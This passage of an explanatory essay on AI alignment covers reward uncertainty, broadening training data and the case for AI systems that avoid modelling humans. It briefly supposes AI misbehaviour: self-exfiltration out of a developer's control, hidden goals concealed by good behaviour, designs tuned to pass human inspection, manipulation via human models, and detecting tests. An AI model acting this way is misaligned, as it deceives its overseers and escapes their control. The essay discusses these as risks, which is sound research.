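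The method also reduced contact with lava when the robot had only raw sensor data, with no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because this made it harder for the robot to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was. Developers therefore have less to prove about the learned reward, but they still need to know that the robot can tell unfamiliar things from familiar ones.

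The maps were small and Alice was a formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles a real designer's mistakes. The true reward also has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. If it has never seen a spill, it will also wrongly leave coffee to spread towards the receipts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to further progress. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, published four years later, takes a similar approach. It hands a decision to the user when its leading hypotheses disagree, and there is a bound on how often it asks. It would ask the user about the coffee, but perhaps not quickly enough.

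### Widening the sample

Developers can also broaden the training data so that fewer things are unfamiliar to the system. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Herd compares the training data to an island and illustrates the idea with forks, which he and his colleagues once trained a neural network to recognise.

If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with training data on both sides. A fork with six is in a bay, because it differs from the training forks only in its number of tines. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea. Herd thinks that training an AI as a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when running the world is about as far from shore.

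Herd recommends widening the sample in two ways. One is to include more kinds of decision, especially dangerous ones. For example, the training would cover what the AI should do if a user argued persuasively that it should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The other is to vary details that shouldn't matter. He cites a 2016 experiment on flight in which varying the colours, lighting and furniture in a simulation helped a system cope with real surroundings.

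Simulated users make it easy to test an assistant on a wider range of requests, which leaves developers with less to prove about how it behaves outside that range. In the earlier example, an assistant succeeded on 95% of requests inside the range of its test, and one real request in ten fell outside it, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. If a wider sample leaves only one request in 100 outside the range, and the assistant still succeeds on 95% of those inside, the overall rate must be between 94% and 95.1%.

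But somebody has to supply the right answers for the new cases. Herd's example is an otherwise flawless AI that notices that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings it could help. Its developers would have to decide in advance what it should conclude. Simulated users could supply the answers for requests about desks, but researchers have checked their answers to strange questions least.

Training an AI to reason about its own goals could also backfire. Suppose developers reward an AI for solving hard problems and keeping users engaged, then add lessons in which it concludes that it is only a helpful assistant. Herd worries that a capable reasoner might notice the conflict and decide the lessons were wrong. Broader training also doesn't directly address an AI that has developed hidden goals and behaves well to protect them. Herd presents broader training as one part of a mixture of methods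 and says little research has tested it directly on alignment.

### Leaving out models of people

The most drastic option is to avoid modelling humans. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more research on this option, mainly because an AI that models people is harder to check.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AI to design a city's public transport. The design looks good to the people who inspect it. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, this is strong evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have produced something that only looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, which makes the mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

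Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and 90% of the good ones pass inspection. If 10% of the bad ones also pass, a design that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors raises the pass rate for bad designs to 80%, that chance falls to 53%, even though the inspectors are just as careful. Avoiding human models doesn't fully remove the problem, because developers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI will also tend to end up with an AI whose designs pass inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

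They also think software bugs would be more dangerous in an AI that models people. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of an AI's goal, a puzzle-solving AI would fail to solve puzzles, but one with a detailed model of what people want might pursue the opposite. A model that predicts how people react is also useful for manipulating them. And if an AI cares about what people value, someone can threaten those things to control it.

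### The moral status of simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about the simulated people themselves. Some computations may be able to feel pain or pleasure, and Bostrom calls mistreating such computations "mind crime". A sufficiently detailed model of a person might have whatever makes people matter morally.

If simulated users could suffer, we would think differently about the experiments that make them convenient. Developers could show the same simulated person fifty ruined desks, erase their memory of Friday, or break their washing machine to see whether they regret throwing away the warranty. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that simulated users can suffer, 300 million tests would involve 300 sufferers on average. But the actual number would probably be either zero or 300 million, because the users are all alike in whatever determines whether they can suffer.

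A more faithful simulation may make the moral problem worse. Yudkowsky thought an AI might be able to predict all of a programmer's answers if it examined the programmer's brain in molecular detail, but only with "some amount of mindcrime". The brain emulation that Wyeth hopes for has the best claim both to mean what the original person means and to have moral status. A language model playing a user has a weaker claim to both, though that doesn't settle whether it has any moral status.

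Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that would avoid the problem by understanding objects and technology but not modelling minds in detail. One design would need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation isn't a person. The test must have no loopholes, yet it must pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work. The AI would also have to recognise when it was starting to model a person, even indirectly, through something people had affected. For example, to explain why the receipts on the desk are in that order, the robot has to think about whoever sorted them.

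### What avoiding human models costs

Christiano thought it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much capability for safety. He also doubted that doing so would make them much safer. He argued that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway.

One reply to Kumar and Garrabrant describes the drawback in terms of information. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things an AI might do. "Avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits, which may be enough for an AI to prevent some disasters but not to do anything useful. In the example with 1,024 kinds of paper, a complete rule for what to keep could take up to 1,024 bits, and a robot with all of them would know a lot about its user.

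Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans. The difficulty is worse for a "do what I mean" AI, which by definition has an explicit model of the user. A robot without such a model could obey "put every sheet dated before March in this box", but the user would have to spell out the task in that much detail.

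*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a later conversation about the choice. Shah argued that avoiding human models also rules out having people oversee how an AI thinks, since the AI would learn about its overseers. Garrabrant thought the approach deserved some effort because so few people were working on it. Shah was willing to steer AI towards physics and engineering, which require less knowledge of people than sales and marketing do.

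Kumar and Garrabrant warned in 2019 that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificial world. Developers have since trained their leading systems on human text. These systems can already predict many of a person's survey answers from an interview, and they can often tell when someone is testing them. Developers can no longer leave human models out of such systems from the start. They would have to remove the models afterwards, without losing the understanding of language that makes the systems useful.

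The option is still available for narrower programs. A language model could turn "tidy my desk" into a list of which objects go where and show it to the user. A separate program, trained only on simulated physics, could then work out how to move a robot's arm. This second program would have no information about what might fool the user. The language model would still determine what went on the list, so the user would have to read it.

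Developers can also automate part of the check. If the robot counts the receipts before it starts and a separate scanner counts them afterwards, a stack that is half blank paper will fail even if it looks complete to a person. This works because someone already knew that the number of receipts mattered.
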